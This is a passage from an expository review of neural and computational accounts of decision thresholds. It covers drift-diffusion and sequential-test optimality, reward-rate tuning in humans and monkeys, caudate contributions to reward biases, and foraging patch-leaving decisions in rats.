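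The model identified a time of commitment on 34.7 per cent of trials. These times varied widely and could come a second or more before the rat moved. To check them, the researchers lined up 9,397 trials at the estimated time of commitment and measured how much clicks at each point influenced the choice. Clicks influenced the choice until that time, when their influence dropped abruptly to zero. The abrupt drop disappeared when the researchers lined up trials by the start of the clicks instead, because the rats had committed at different times.

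The estimated commitment times depend partly on when the clicks occurred, so this check is not fully independent of the model. But if they had been meaningless, later clicks should have kept some influence. Rats were also less accurate on trials with no detectable commitment, and commitment was easier to detect when the evidence was strong. Both results make sense if the clicks sometimes ended before the total reached its threshold.

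The change in neural activity is therefore a useful marker of commitment, at least on trials where the model can detect it, but it may not cause the commitment. Luo and colleagues suggest that a signal from the midbrain could trigger the change, but they did not test this. If the change does cause commitment, triggering it early should make a rat ignore the remaining clicks and stick with whichever side was ahead.

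### Looking for a decision centre across the brain

Choice-related activity in LIP, the colliculus, the frontal cortex and the striatum might come from a single undiscovered decision centre, which would be hard to find by recording from a few areas at a time. The International Brain Laboratory, a research collaboration, therefore trained 139 mice in 12 laboratories on the same task and inserted 699 probes across the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 621,733 neurons in 279 areas, a count that includes signals mixed from several neurons. The main analyses used 62,857 clearly separated neurons from 201 areas.

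In one experiment, mice turned a wheel to centre a striped patch that appeared on the left or right of a screen. About 0.5 per cent of neurons responded differently to left and right patches in the first tenth of a second after the patch appeared. About 4 per cent fired differently for left and right turns in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, even when the stimulus was the same. These choice signals were spread across the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Many of the strongest were in the midbrain and hindbrain, and some of the earliest appeared almost simultaneously in the thalamus and cortex.

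Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems produce the behaviour. The map makes it unlikely that information about the choice stays in one place until the animal moves. It is weaker evidence about where the decision is made, because a single centre could send the result across the brain in well under a tenth of a second. Silencing experiments like those of Zatka-Haas and colleagues are needed to find out which areas affect the choice.

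Many of the choice signals may also reflect the movement rather than the decision. Before a mouse turns the wheel, its brain has to prepare the muscles, and it may send copies of the motor command to other areas so that they can anticipate the movement's effects. Both kinds of activity would differ between left and right turns. Meshulam and colleagues analysed only the period before the wheel moved, which ruled out sensations caused by turning it but not preparation or copies of the command.

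Other small movements can begin even earlier and produce their own sensory feedback. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, studied mice that heard a tone, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked to the left or right. High-speed video of their faces and paws often showed which side they would choose before they licked. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a computer scored 0.66 on average at predicting the side from video of the later part of the tone and the waiting period. The movements that predicted the choice differed between mice. Some mice moved their jaws, others also swung a paw, and some showed few signs of which side they would choose.

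Wang and colleagues used the computer's mistakes to separate choice from movement. If a mouse looked as though it would lick left but then licked right, a neuron related to the choice should fire as it normally does before a right lick, while a neuron related to the small movements should fire as it does before a left lick. Neurons related to choice outnumbered those related to movement by 4.8 to 1 in a frontal area that controls licking, 4.3 to 1 in the midbrain, and only 1.2 to 1 in the medulla, part of the hindbrain.

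Choice signals in the frontal cortex and midbrain are therefore not just a by-product of small movements that the cameras could see. The strong hindbrain signals in the brain-wide map should be interpreted more cautiously, because Wang and colleagues found the closest link between neural activity and movement in the medulla, which is part of the hindbrain. However, the two tasks involve different movements, so the ratio for licking may not apply to turning a wheel. Even neural activity that follows the choice rather than the small movements may reflect preparation for the lick.

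### Ways to change the threshold

An animal in a hurry has to decide on less evidence. The brain can lower the amount it requires without changing the firing rate that triggers a movement. Suppose an animal chooses when either of two groups of neurons reaches 20 spikes per second. If both groups start at 5, each has to gain 15. If extra input raises both starting points to 10, each has to gain only 10, the same as if the threshold had fallen to 15 instead. Raising baseline activity therefore makes decisions faster and less accurate.

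Amplifying both the evidence and the noise has a similar effect to lowering the threshold. In the drift-diffusion model, doubling the drift A and the noise c while keeping the threshold z at 1 gives the same error rate and decision time as halving z to 0.5. Standage and colleagues describe how extra excitation could do this in a circuit where competing groups of neurons inhibit each other and excite themselves. If every group receives the same extra input, feedback within the circuit becomes stronger and one group pulls ahead sooner, leaving less time to average out the noise.

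Urgency lowers the effective threshold over the course of a single decision. If both groups in the race receive a signal that grows by 5 spikes per second every second, after two seconds it adds 10 spikes per second to each group's firing rate, so the evidence has to add 10 fewer to reach the threshold. This can make sense when some decisions are harder than others, because a long deliberation suggests that the evidence is weak and that more waiting may not help much. Thura and Cisek's recordings suggest that the basal ganglia could provide this urgency signal.

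These possibilities matter because the firing rate at the moment of choice does not always change as a simple threshold model predicts. Standage and colleagues discuss an experiment by Richard Heitz and Jeffrey Schall, who recorded from the frontal eye field, a cortical area that helps control eye movements, while monkeys searched for a target. A cue told the monkeys whether to favour speed or accuracy. Neurons related to the eye movement were more active at the moment of choice when the monkeys hurried, although they should have been less active if hurrying lowered the firing rate needed for a choice. Their baseline activity was also higher, and their activity rose more steeply.

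Hurrying evidently changed several parts of the process at once. In a model fitted only to choices and response times, all these changes might appear as a lower threshold, so a fitted threshold is a useful summary of behaviour but poor evidence of which neurons have changed.

The basal ganglia could also change the threshold through their output. Suppose that neurons in the superior colliculus burst when input from LIP exceeds inhibition from the SNr by 20 units. If the inhibition is 30, LIP has to supply 50, but if the inhibition falls to 10, LIP has to supply only 30. The monkey then decides on less evidence, even though the collicular neurons are as sensitive as before.

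Yu, Verstynen and Rubin (2026) simulated a larger version of this circuit in *How the dynamic interplay of cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic pathways shapes the time course*. They generated 300 networks with realistic firing rates and gave each one 50 choices between left and right. A choice ended when either of two groups of thalamic neurons reached 30 spikes per second. In fast networks, the direct pathway soon dominated, and the effective evidence threshold collapsed early. In slow networks, the indirect pathway and a route from the GPe back to the striatum prolonged deliberation. The pathways changed how much evidence the network needed to reach the fixed firing rate that ended a choice. They also changed the drift towards one option, so the basal ganglia in this model do more than set a threshold.

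The simulation shows that such a circuit could work this way, and an experiment with the moving-dots task could test whether the real circuit does. Yoshida and Hikosaka found that blocking excitation of the SNr made monkeys' eye movements start sooner, but their task did not require the monkeys to weigh noisy evidence. If SNr output helps to set the threshold, reducing that output on one side while monkeys judge moving dots should have the opposite effects to silencing the colliculus. Choices towards the opposite side should become more frequent, faster and less sensitive to the evidence, and LIP should be less active when the monkey makes them. If those choices become faster but no less sensitive to the evidence, and LIP still reaches its usual firing rate, the SNr probably affects only how quickly the eyes move after the decision.

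## Testing choices against the reward-maximising standard

A monkey that stops deliberating when its evidence reaches a threshold may be following an excellent policy or a poor one. To tell which, researchers have to calculate how well the best policy would do on the same task. For choices between two options, statisticians had most of the necessary mathematics by the 1940s.

### The fastest test for a given accuracy

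Suppose a bag contains either 60 per cent red beads and 40 per cent blue ones, or the reverse. A person draws one bead at a time, puts it back, and continues until ready to say which bag it is. A mostly red bag yields a red bead 1.5 times as often as a mostly blue one, so each red bead multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 1.5, and each blue bead divides them by 1.5. Under the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the person updates these odds after each draw and stops when they reach a fixed level in favour of either bag.

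If both kinds of bag are equally likely at the start, a lead of seven red beads gives odds of about 17 to 1 that the bag is the mostly red kind. The odds are the same whether the person has drawn seven red beads in a row or 27 red and 20 blue. A person who stops at a lead of seven is right about 94 per cent of the time and draws about 31 beads on average. Someone who fixed the number of draws in advance would need about 60 to be equally accurate, because they would keep drawing even after a decisive early lead.

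Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, among all methods that allow a given probability of error, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) takes the least time on average. Bogacz and Gurney (2007) state this result in *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*. The drift-diffusion model is a continuous version of the SPRT if the evidence has the same strength on every trial.

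The proof assumes two options, independent samples, and a chooser who knows how likely each sample is under each option. The last assumption fails in most moving-dots experiments because they mix easy and hard trials unpredictably. The same running total then means different odds on different trials, so the falling threshold that urgency produces can do better than a fixed one. The gain may be small, according to *Of monkeys and men*, a review of impatience in perceptual decisions.

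The SPRT also takes the error rate as given. It is the fastest way to be right 94 per cent of the time, but it does not determine whether that accuracy is worth the time it takes the animal.

### A version for many options in the basal ganglia

No single test is best in this sense when there are three or more options. The multihypothesis version of the SPRT comes close, because its average decision time approaches the minimum as the permitted error rate shrinks towards zero. It calculates the probability that each option is the right one and acts as soon as one of these probabilities is high enough. If all the options are equally likely at the start and y<sub>i</sub> is the suitably scaled evidence total for option i, then

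P<sub>i</sub> = exp(y<sub>i</sub>) / Σ exp(y<sub>k</sub>)

where the sum runs over all the options. Division is awkward for neurons, but taking the logarithm turns it into subtraction. Reversing the sign then gives a quantity that falls as an option becomes more probable:

output<sub>i</sub> = −ln P<sub>i</sub> = −y<sub>i</sub> + ln Σ exp(y<sub>k</sub>)

Bogacz and Gurney propose that the output nuclei of the basal ganglia compute this quantity. In their account, the cortex adds up the evidence for each option. The direct pathway carries the first term, −y<sub>i</sub>, as focused inhibition. The nuclei along the indirect pathway, including the subthalamic nucleus, supply the second term, which is the same for every channel.

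| Evidence totals | Probability of the leader | Leader's output | Rivals' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.41, 2.41 |
| 5, 2, 1 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 3.07, 4.07 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.41, 2.41 |

An animal that wants to be 90 per cent sure must wait until an output drops below about 0.11, so it acts in the middle row and keeps deliberating in the other two. A simpler circuit that acted whenever any total reached 5 would also act on totals of 5, 4 and 3, when the leading option has only a two-thirds chance of being right. The shared term prevents this by rising when several options have strong support.

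The formula resembles the Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave model, but the diffuse excitation is no longer a plain sum of the bids. In the simplified version of that model, five competing actions with bids of 4 could block an action with a bid of 10. With the same numbers as evidence totals, the new formula gives the leading action a probability of 0.99 and an output of 0.01, so it is easily selected.

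A circuit that could compute an optimal test does not necessarily do so. Neurons would have to approximate exponentials and a logarithm to compute the formula's shared term. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* notes that the formula could be mapped onto brain areas in several ways, so the wiring is consistent with the theory but does not show which version is correct. *A probabilistic, distributed, recursive mechanism for decision-making in the brain* adds that a model can reproduce an animal's choices and response times even if the brain does not perform a similar computation, so researchers also need to compare the model's internal quantities with neural activity.

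In one such comparison, the simplest version fits the data poorly. Its formula depends only on how far the leading option's total is ahead of the others, so the leading total should vary from one decision to the next. For example, totals of 5, 2 and 1 could end one trial and 8, 5 and 4 another, because the gaps are the same. But neurons in the lateral intraparietal area reach about the same firing rate before each choice. Inhibition between options within the cortex could explain this, as could feedback to the cortex from the basal ganglia, which the recursive model includes.

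The shared term should also be visible in the subthalamic nucleus. *Conflict Detection in a Sequential Decision Task* calculated this term after every stimulus in a sequence, to compare it with recordings from the human subthalamic nucleus. The rhythmic response there lasted longer when the evidence conflicted. That fits the idea that the nucleus responds to competition between options, but many other formulas would also give a larger value when options conflict.

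Bogacz and Gurney limit their claim to well-practised tasks, where the animal already knows which response goes with which stimulus. The formula also includes probabilities but not rewards, so it needs another rule when one correct answer earns a larger reward than another.

### Where the threshold should be

Reward rate supplies the missing standard for the threshold. Suppose that each correct answer earns one drop of juice, an error earns nothing, and two seconds pass on each trial in addition to the decision itself. Then

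reward rate = accuracy / (mean decision time + 2)

With the drift A and the noise c both set to 1, the drift-diffusion model gives the accuracy and decision time for any threshold z.

| Threshold z | Accuracy | Mean decision time | Drops per second | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 s | 0.250 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.09 s | 0.309 | 93% |
| 0.65 | 79% | 0.37 s | 0.331 | 100% |
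| 1.0 | 88% | 0.76 s | 0.319 | 96% |
| 1.3 | 93% | 1.12 s | 0.298 | 90% |
| 2.0 | 98% | 1.93 s | 0.250 | 75% |

The best threshold is about 0.65, at which the animal is wrong on one trial in five. Reward changes fairly little around this value. An animal that sets its threshold at 1.0, about 50 per cent too high, still earns about 96 per cent of the maximum reward, while one that sets it too low by the same amount, at 0.3, earns about 93 per cent. Animals therefore lose less reward by being too cautious than by being too hasty to the same degree.

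High percentages can also overstate how well an animal chooses. An animal that guesses immediately, without looking at the dots, already earns 75 per cent of what the best policy would earn, so one that earns 94 per cent has achieved only about three-quarters of the possible improvement over guessing.

Bogacz (2007), in a review of optimal decision theories, argues that tests of this kind give animals a clear evolutionary advantage because they raise the rate of reward for correct choices. The phrase "correct choices" is the weak point in this argument. *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off* (Standage, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes an objection by Pirrone and colleagues that most natural choices reward the animal whichever option it takes. For example, a bird choosing between two berries gets a berry either way. If the berries are nearly the same size, a circuit tuned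 for accuracy would take a long time to choose between them, even though the difference hardly matters.

### How people set their thresholds

*Optimal or not; depends on the task* summarises earlier work as showing that people mostly adopt strategies too cautious to maximise reward rate, waiting too long before they choose. By contrast, *Of monkeys and men* describes experiments in which people's fitted thresholds were consistent with the best ones, although some participants still set theirs too high, at least before they knew the task well. Standage, Wang and colleagues discuss a simulated learner that similarly starts with a high threshold and lowers it with experience until the reward rate reaches its maximum.

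Part of the apparent over-caution may come from the fast pace of the experiments. If the two-second wait in the example becomes ten seconds, the best threshold rises from 0.65 to about 1.45, because an error wastes more time. A person who always used a threshold of 1 would look too cautious in the fast version and too hasty in the slow one. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* notes that earlier experiments mostly ran at a fast pace, and reports a different result from a slower task.

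How a session ends could also affect how well people maximise reward rate. Quick answers leave room for more trials when a session lasts for a fixed time, but only end it sooner when the number of trials is fixed. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, compared otherwise equivalent versions of the two arrangements. They found that people did at least as well with a fixed number of trials, even though the value of speed might seem less obvious there.

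Decisions made under a deadline fall short of the reward-maximising standard more clearly. The best policy is to lower the threshold as time runs out, so that an answer arrives before the deadline even if it is little better than a guess. Accuracy should therefore fall almost to chance for answers given just before the deadline. Standage, Wang and colleagues report that Karsilar and colleagues tested this prediction and found only a slight decline. A model with a fixed threshold described the behaviour well.

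Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes offered a satisficing explanation for over-caution in 2010. In their account, people are unsure how long they will wait between trials, so they favour a threshold that remains good enough if their estimate is wrong. For example, a person who wants at least 95 per cent of the best reward rate, and whose wait could be either two seconds or ten, would favour a threshold that meets that target for both waits.

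| Threshold z | Share of the maximum, 2-second wait | Share of the maximum, 10-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 100% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 96% | 98% |
| 1.45 | 87% | 100% |

Only the middle threshold meets the standard in both cases, though it is not the best choice in either. If the wait turns out to be two seconds, an experimenter will conclude that the person is too cautious.

A person trying to maximise reward could also choose a threshold above 0.65. Someone who thought the two waits were equally likely, and wanted the highest reward rate on average, would choose about 0.75. A high threshold is therefore consistent with robust satisficing but cannot establish it. To distinguish the two accounts, an experimenter would have to vary how uncertain people are about the wait and check whether their thresholds move by the amount each account predicts.

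Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015), in *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, found that people tended to decide sooner than would maximise their reward. Seven people judged whether they were heading slightly left or right of straight ahead. On each trial they felt the motion, saw a moving pattern that simulated it, or both. When the visual pattern was clearest, people were less accurate with both senses than with vision alone, despite having more evidence. A single threshold for how much evidence to gather before deciding cannot produce that result, and because the conditions came in random order, people must have changed their thresholds from one trial to the next.

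The researchers compared each person's reward rate with that of a model whose thresholds they had tuned to maximise it. Nobody received an actual reward, so they counted each correct answer as one unit. The median person achieved 93.7 per cent of the maximum, whereas guessing immediately would have cut people's reward rates by 25 to 30 per cent.

The score depended on how the ideal chooser was defined, even though people's behaviour was the same in every comparison. Requiring the model to use the same threshold for clear and unclear visual patterns raised the median to 94.5 per cent, because the model could then earn less reward. Adding a small penalty for each second of deliberation raised it to about 95 per cent. Removing each person's habitual preference for answering left or right from the model, but not from their behaviour, lowered it to about 88 per cent.

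The thresholds were too low under all the deliberation costs that Drugowitsch and colleagues considered. In some conditions, one participant would have done best by watching the stimulus for its full two seconds. This counts against the robust account, at least in this task, because uncertainty about the wait should raise thresholds. Drift in thresholds from trial to trial should also raise them, since setting a threshold too low loses more reward than setting it too high.

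Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that people had not finished learning their thresholds by trial and error. Such learning is faster when changing a threshold has a larger effect on reward, so the thresholds that strongly affect reward should end up close to their best values, while the others may remain far away. The data showed this pattern, as the worst-set thresholds were mostly those for vision alone, where errors reduced reward only slightly. But any process that first corrects the mistakes that lose the most reward would produce the same pattern. For unfinished learning to explain why the thresholds were too low, people must also have started with low ones, and the researchers did not track the learning.

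A person may also give accuracy or speed more weight than the experimenter's formula does. Hsiao and Lo (2013), in *A plastic corticostriatal circuit model of adaptation in perceptual decision making*, simulated a circuit in which the threshold depends on the connections from the cortex to the caudate nucleus, the part of the striatum most involved in eye movements. Stronger connections lower the threshold, and dopamine adjusts their strength. Different dopamine settings produced faster or more accurate decisions, and each setting was optimal once reward rate was weighted by a matching preference for speed or accuracy. This is a plausible source of individual differences, but if researchers infer the preference from the threshold, every threshold will look optimal. They would need to measure the preference in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another.

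### Three monkeys and unequal rewards

*Ongoing, rational calibration of reward-driven perceptual biases* (Fan, Gold and Ding, 2018) compared choices with the best policy in more detail. Three monkeys judged which way dots were moving and answered when ready. Correct answers for one direction earned more juice than for the other, and the direction with the larger reward switched between blocks of 30 to 50 trials. Errors earned nothing and added a delay. The monkeys made 84,329 choices over 141 sessions and almost never made mistakes on easy trials, so they clearly understood the task.

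When the direction of the dots is hard to judge, a monkey can get more reward by favouring the side with the larger reward. The drift-diffusion model allows two ways of doing this. A drift bias adds a constant amount to the evidence at every moment, as if a few extra dots were always moving towards that side. A starting-point bias starts the decision closer to that side's threshold, so the monkey needs less evidence to choose it. The drift bias has more influence the longer the monkey deliberates, while the starting-point bias matters most for quick decisions, so response times can help to separate them. To maximise reward, the monkeys should have used both biases in favour of the larger reward.

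They used too much drift bias, and their starting-point bias tended to favour the smaller reward. The table gives the average fitted values, with drift bias in percentage points of dots moving together. A starting point of 0.5 is midway between the thresholds, and higher values are closer to the "right" threshold.

| Monkey | Large reward ÷ small reward | Drift bias, large reward on left | Drift bias, large reward on right | Start, large reward on left | Start, large reward on right | Share of maximum reward per trial |
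|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.34 | 6 left | 8 right | 0.60 | 0.57 | 97.7% |
| C | 1.91 | 14 left | 21 right | 0.62 | 0.40 | 98.4% |
| A | 2.45 | 22 left | 27 right | 0.57 | 0.39 | 98.3% |

When the larger reward was on the left, monkey C treated the dots as if another 14 per cent of them were moving left, yet it started its decision closer to the threshold for answering right. Monkey F started closer to the "right" threshold whichever side had the larger reward, so its starting point favoured the less rewarded side only when the larger reward was on the left.

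These errors reduce reward very little because the two biases partly cancel and the reward function is nearly flat around its peak. To calculate the maximum in the last column, Fan, Gold and Ding kept each monkey's own sensitivity, overall distance between thresholds and movement delays, and searched only for the best pair of biases. A monkey could therefore score 98 per cent even if its thresholds were much too high or too low.

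In many cases, the monkeys would have earned at least as much with no bias, so a score of 98 per cent does not show that the biases were helping. Changes between sessions are better evidence that the monkeys responded to reward. Both biases shifted with the shape of the reward function, which varied with the ratio of the rewards and with how well the monkey saw the motion that day. The biases also varied more where the flat region was larger, though that comparison rests on only six points, two for each monkey.

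Neither maximising accuracy nor balancing accuracy against reward explains why the monkeys' starting point was biased towards the less valuable answer. If they cared only about accuracy, both biases should have been zero. A compromise would have reduced the starting-point bias without reversing it.

### Climbing towards the peak and stopping early

Fan, Gold and Ding explain the errors with a model that changes the biases step by step in whichever direction raises reward most steeply, then stops before it reaches the top. A made-up reward function shows how this can leave one bias pointing the wrong way. Let d be the drift bias and s the starting-point bias, with positive values favouring the larger reward:

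reward = 100 − (d + s − 4)<sup>2</sup> − 0.1 × (d − s)<sup>2</sup>

Reward peaks at 100 when d and s are both 2. It falls steeply as the total bias moves away from 4, but only gently as the monkey divides that total less evenly between d and s. High rewards therefore form a long, narrow ridge on a plot of d and s.

Suppose the monkey reacts to the unequal rewards with a very large drift bias (d = 10) and no starting-point bias (s = 0). The total is far too large, and the steepest way up reduces both biases, which makes s negative. The monkey soon reaches the ridge, where further progress is slow. If it stops at a reward of 97, d is about 4.7 and s is about −0.7. The drift bias is then too large and the starting-point bias favours the smaller reward, as in the real monkeys. If the monkey kept climbing, s would turn positive and both biases would eventually settle at 2.

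Other starting points lead to different errors with the same reward.

| Initial reaction | d and s at the start | d and s when reward reaches 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Too much drift bias | 10, 0 | 4.7, −0.7 |
| Too much starting-point bias | 0, 10 | −0.7, 4.7 |
| Too much of both | 10, 10 | 2.9, 2.9 |
| No bias | 0, 0 | 1.1, 1.1 |

Fan, Gold and Ding compared the same four possibilities using reward functions calculated for each monkey and session. Only the one that began with too much drift bias reproduced the monkeys' errors. It also best predicted how the biases changed from session to session. Randomly chosen starting points did not reproduce the errors, so the shape of the reward function alone does not explain them.

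The model's success depends on two assumptions that came partly from the data. It stopped climbing when its average reward matched what the monkey had earned in that session, as estimated from the fitted biases. It could not have predicted that the monkeys would settle for 98 per cent rather than 90, because that level came from their behaviour. The researchers also tried four starting points and kept the one that fitted best. The model does explain the direction of the errors and why two seemingly unrelated biases changed together.

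There is some independent reason to expect a large initial bias. In this task, too little bias loses more reward than too much, and animals in other experiments have also overreacted at first and then corrected themselves. But no one observed the monkeys making this adjustment. Their biases were similar in the early and late halves of each block, so any adjustment must have finished very quickly. Fan, Gold and Ding propose a way to test where the adjustment begins. If a monkey became more cautious or more sensitive to the motion, reward could change more steeply with the starting-point bias, and the initial overreaction should then shift to that bias.

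Stopping at a sufficient reward is also hard to distinguish from learning that becomes very slow when further adjustments barely change the reward. Fan, Gold and Ding acknowledge that other stopping rules would probably lead to similar end points. The monkeys' share of the maximum reward did not rise over dozens of sessions, which counts against slow but continuing improvement. However, the reward ratio changed between sessions and the side with the larger reward changed between blocks, so the monkeys may have had to start learning again after each change.

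Making the reward function steeper along the ridge would help to distinguish the explanations. In the example, suppose the experimenter changes the 0.1 in the formula to 0.4. A monkey that is content with a reward of 97 will still stop at about 97, although its biases will now be closer to the best ones. A monkey that stops when the slope becomes too gentle to follow will continue to about 99. Only the first monkey is satisficing in Simon's sense, because it has an aspiration level for reward. To avoid fitting that level after the fact, researchers could estimate it from some sessions and use it to predict the rest.

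### The caudate nucleus and the two biases

The same laboratory looked for the source of these biases in the caudate nucleus. Doi, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *The caudate nucleus contributes causally to decisions*, recorded 142 caudate neurons in monkeys C and F during the unequal-reward task. In 101 neurons, activity depended on both the motion and the rewards during at least one part of the trial. The caudate therefore receives both kinds of information the monkeys had to combine.

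The researchers then passed a weak current through 55 sites on a random half of the trials, while the monkeys watched the dots. The current changed choices or response times at 48 sites, and at 27 of these the effect depended on which side offered the larger reward. The current did not simply trigger eye movements.

On trials without stimulation, a monkey's starting-point bias favoured the smaller reward more strongly in sessions when the monkey relied more on drift bias. This would be expected if the monkey were at different places along a ridge like the one in the example. Stimulation changed both biases, and the changes followed almost the same line. Changes that did not depend on the reward were not linked in this way.

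Fitting a model can create a false relationship of this kind, because some of one bias can end up in the estimate of the other. Doi and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the fitted values between sessions, simulating new choices from them and fitting the model again. The relationship disappeared, so the fitting procedure is unlikely to have produced it. They conclude that the caudate helps coordinate the two biases rather than merely passing on one or the other.

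Doi and colleagues cite conflicting evidence from an earlier experiment, in which damage to the striatum on both sides of the brain changed how vigorously rats acted but not how they combined smells with expected rewards. The rats may have compensated for the permanent damage, and the experiment also used a different species and task.

Fan, Gold and Ding (2020), in *Frontal eye field and caudate neurons make different contributions*, compared 140 caudate neurons with 149 neurons in the frontal eye field, which sends signals to the caudate. The comparison helps narrow down what the caudate contributes. If neurons represent the running total of evidence, a drift bias should make their activity climb faster when the answer they respond to most strongly brings a larger reward. A starting-point bias could appear as a difference in activity before the dots begin to move.

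In the frontal eye field, neurons that distinguished between the two answers showed the expected change in slope, and the change was larger in sessions with more drift bias (correlations of about 0.5). The correlations were not significant within any single monkey, so they may partly reflect differences between the animals. Caudate neurons showed no positive correlation, but most of them came from monkeys C and F, whose drift biases varied less than monkey A's, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

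Neither area's activity matched the starting-point bias. Many neurons changed their activity before the motion began, depending on which side had the larger reward. But neurons in the frontal eye field tended to be more active when their preferred answer earned the larger reward, which would suggest a bias towards that answer, while the monkeys' behaviour tended to show a starting-point bias towards the other one. Trials with a larger difference in early activity did not show a larger starting-point bias either.

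Fan and colleagues therefore suggest that the caudate adjusts the balance between the two biases while other areas put them into effect. This would explain why stimulating the caudate changes both biases even though its neurons do not clearly represent either. Their proposal remains a hypothesis, because the stimulating current can also affect distant areas connected to the caudate. None of these experiments has found a signal that the monkey's reward is sufficient.

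Silencing the caudate on both sides during the same task would be a useful next test. If the caudate coordinates the two biases, they should stop varying together from session to session. Earnings should also fall, because a large drift bias would no longer come with a starting-point bias that offsets it. If the biases still vary together, the coordination probably happens elsewhere, and the electrical current in the earlier experiment may have disturbed it from a distance.

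## Accepting an offer or continuing to search

In most of the tasks described so far, the animal knows both of its options from the start. Outside the laboratory, options often come one at a time, as they did for Simon's house seller. The animal then needs a threshold for accepting an option, and researchers can compare that threshold with the best possible threshold.

### The best acceptance threshold

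Suppose that each offer is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, and that every look at an offer costs c. The animal takes the first offer above its threshold t and cannot return to an offer it has refused. A share 1 − t of offers pass, so it looks at 1/(1 − t) of them on average. The offer it takes is worth (1 + t)/2 on average, which gives

net gain = (1 + t)/2 − c/(1 − t)

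To find the best threshold, consider an animal holding an offer worth exactly t. If it looks again, its chance of finding something better is 1 − t, and the average improvement is then (1 − t)/2. Another look is therefore worth (1 − t)²/2. The animal should refuse offers as long as this is more than c, and the two are equal when

t = 1 − √(2c)

| Threshold t | Average number of looks | Net gain, c = 0.02 | Net gain, c = 0.005 |
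|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.480 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.710 | 0.740 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.783 | 0.833 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.750 | 0.900 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.575 | 0.875 |

When each look reduces the payoff by 0.02, the best threshold is 0.8. An animal that uses it behaves exactly like a satisficer, taking the first offer that is good enough and ignoring the possibility of a better one, yet no other policy earns more. A poorer threshold of 0.7 still nets the animal 0.783, or 98 per cent of the maximum, so correcting it through learning or evolution would add little.

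Changing the cost of looking, c, separates the two kinds of chooser better than measuring a single threshold. If c falls from 0.02 to 0.005, an optimiser that knows about the change raises its threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, while an animal with a fixed standard stays at 0.8 and nets an average of 0.875 instead of 0.900. If c rises to 0.08, the optimiser lowers its threshold to 0.6. The size of each change matters as well as its direction, because Simon's aspiration level can also move.

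Changing only the best offers gives a more specific test. Suppose the top fifth of offers, which used to lie between 0.8 and 1, now spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2. A fifth of all offers still exceed 0.8, so an aspiration level that depends only on how easily the animal finds satisfactory offers should not change. But with c at 0.02, the best threshold rises to about 0.92, because a very good offer is now worth a longer wait. In either test, the animal needs enough experience to learn what has changed, or an optimiser that learns slowly will look like a satisficer.

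### Leaving a patch that is running out

Food often comes in patches, such as a berry bush, that yield less the longer an animal feeds there. Staying in the patch is then an offer that keeps getting worse. The marginal value theorem, published by the American ecologist Eric Charnov in 1976, gives the best time to leave. According to the review *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience*, the animal should leave when its current rate of intake falls below the average rate for the whole environment, including travel between patches.

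Suppose a bush yields 10 berries per minute at first and the rate drops by one berry per minute for every minute an animal stays. After s minutes the animal has collected 10s − s²/2 berries. If the next bush is 2.5 minutes away, the animal maximizes its average intake by leaving after 5 minutes with 37.5 berries. Its average over the 7.5-minute cycle is then 5 berries per minute, the same as the bush's yield when it leaves. If the next bush is 16 minutes away, the animal should stay for 8 minutes, until the yield is down to 2 per minute. Longer travel lowers the average, so it is worth staying until the bush is more depleted.

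Rats respond to most of these variables in the direction the theorem predicts. In one experiment in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, the first trial in a patch gave 90 microlitres of reward, and the reward then fell by 8 microlitres per trial in some patches and 16 in others. Rats left about 2.6 trials earlier when the reward fell faster. But they stayed about 2 trials longer than the theorem predicts, and the excess was larger when the reward fell slowly.

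Many experiments have found such overstaying. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* used simulations to find the most profitable lengths of stay. Both male and female rats stayed longer than that, though they still tended to earn rewards at a high rate. Overstaying is not universal, however. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, humans overstayed but gerbils did not, even though the experimenters had told the humans that trying to find every reward would harm their results.

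The direction of the error can also change within one species. *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* reports that a large sample of rats stayed too long when the delay between patches was short and left too early when it was long. A fixed standard for leaving would produce both errors. An animal that always leaves a berry bush when the yield drops to 3 berries per minute stays for 7 minutes, which is 2 minutes too long when the next bush is near and 1 minute too short when it is far. It still gets 96 per cent of the maximum in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. The rats did stay longer when the delay was longer, so their standard was not completely fixed, but they seem to have adjusted it too little. An animal might do this if it learned slowly about each delay or misjudged its length.

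Overstaying might also be sensible for an animal whose behaviour varies. *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* mentions the idea that overstaying compensates for this variability. In the berry example with the near bush, staying 2 minutes too long reduces the rate to 4 per cent below the best, while leaving 2 minutes too early reduces it to 7 per cent below, so an animal with poor timing should aim to leave slightly late. The same paper suggests that animals may instead overstay because they are inferring the state of the patch from uncertain evidence, particularly when the patch decays quickly.

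### Cingulate neurons that rise towards leaving

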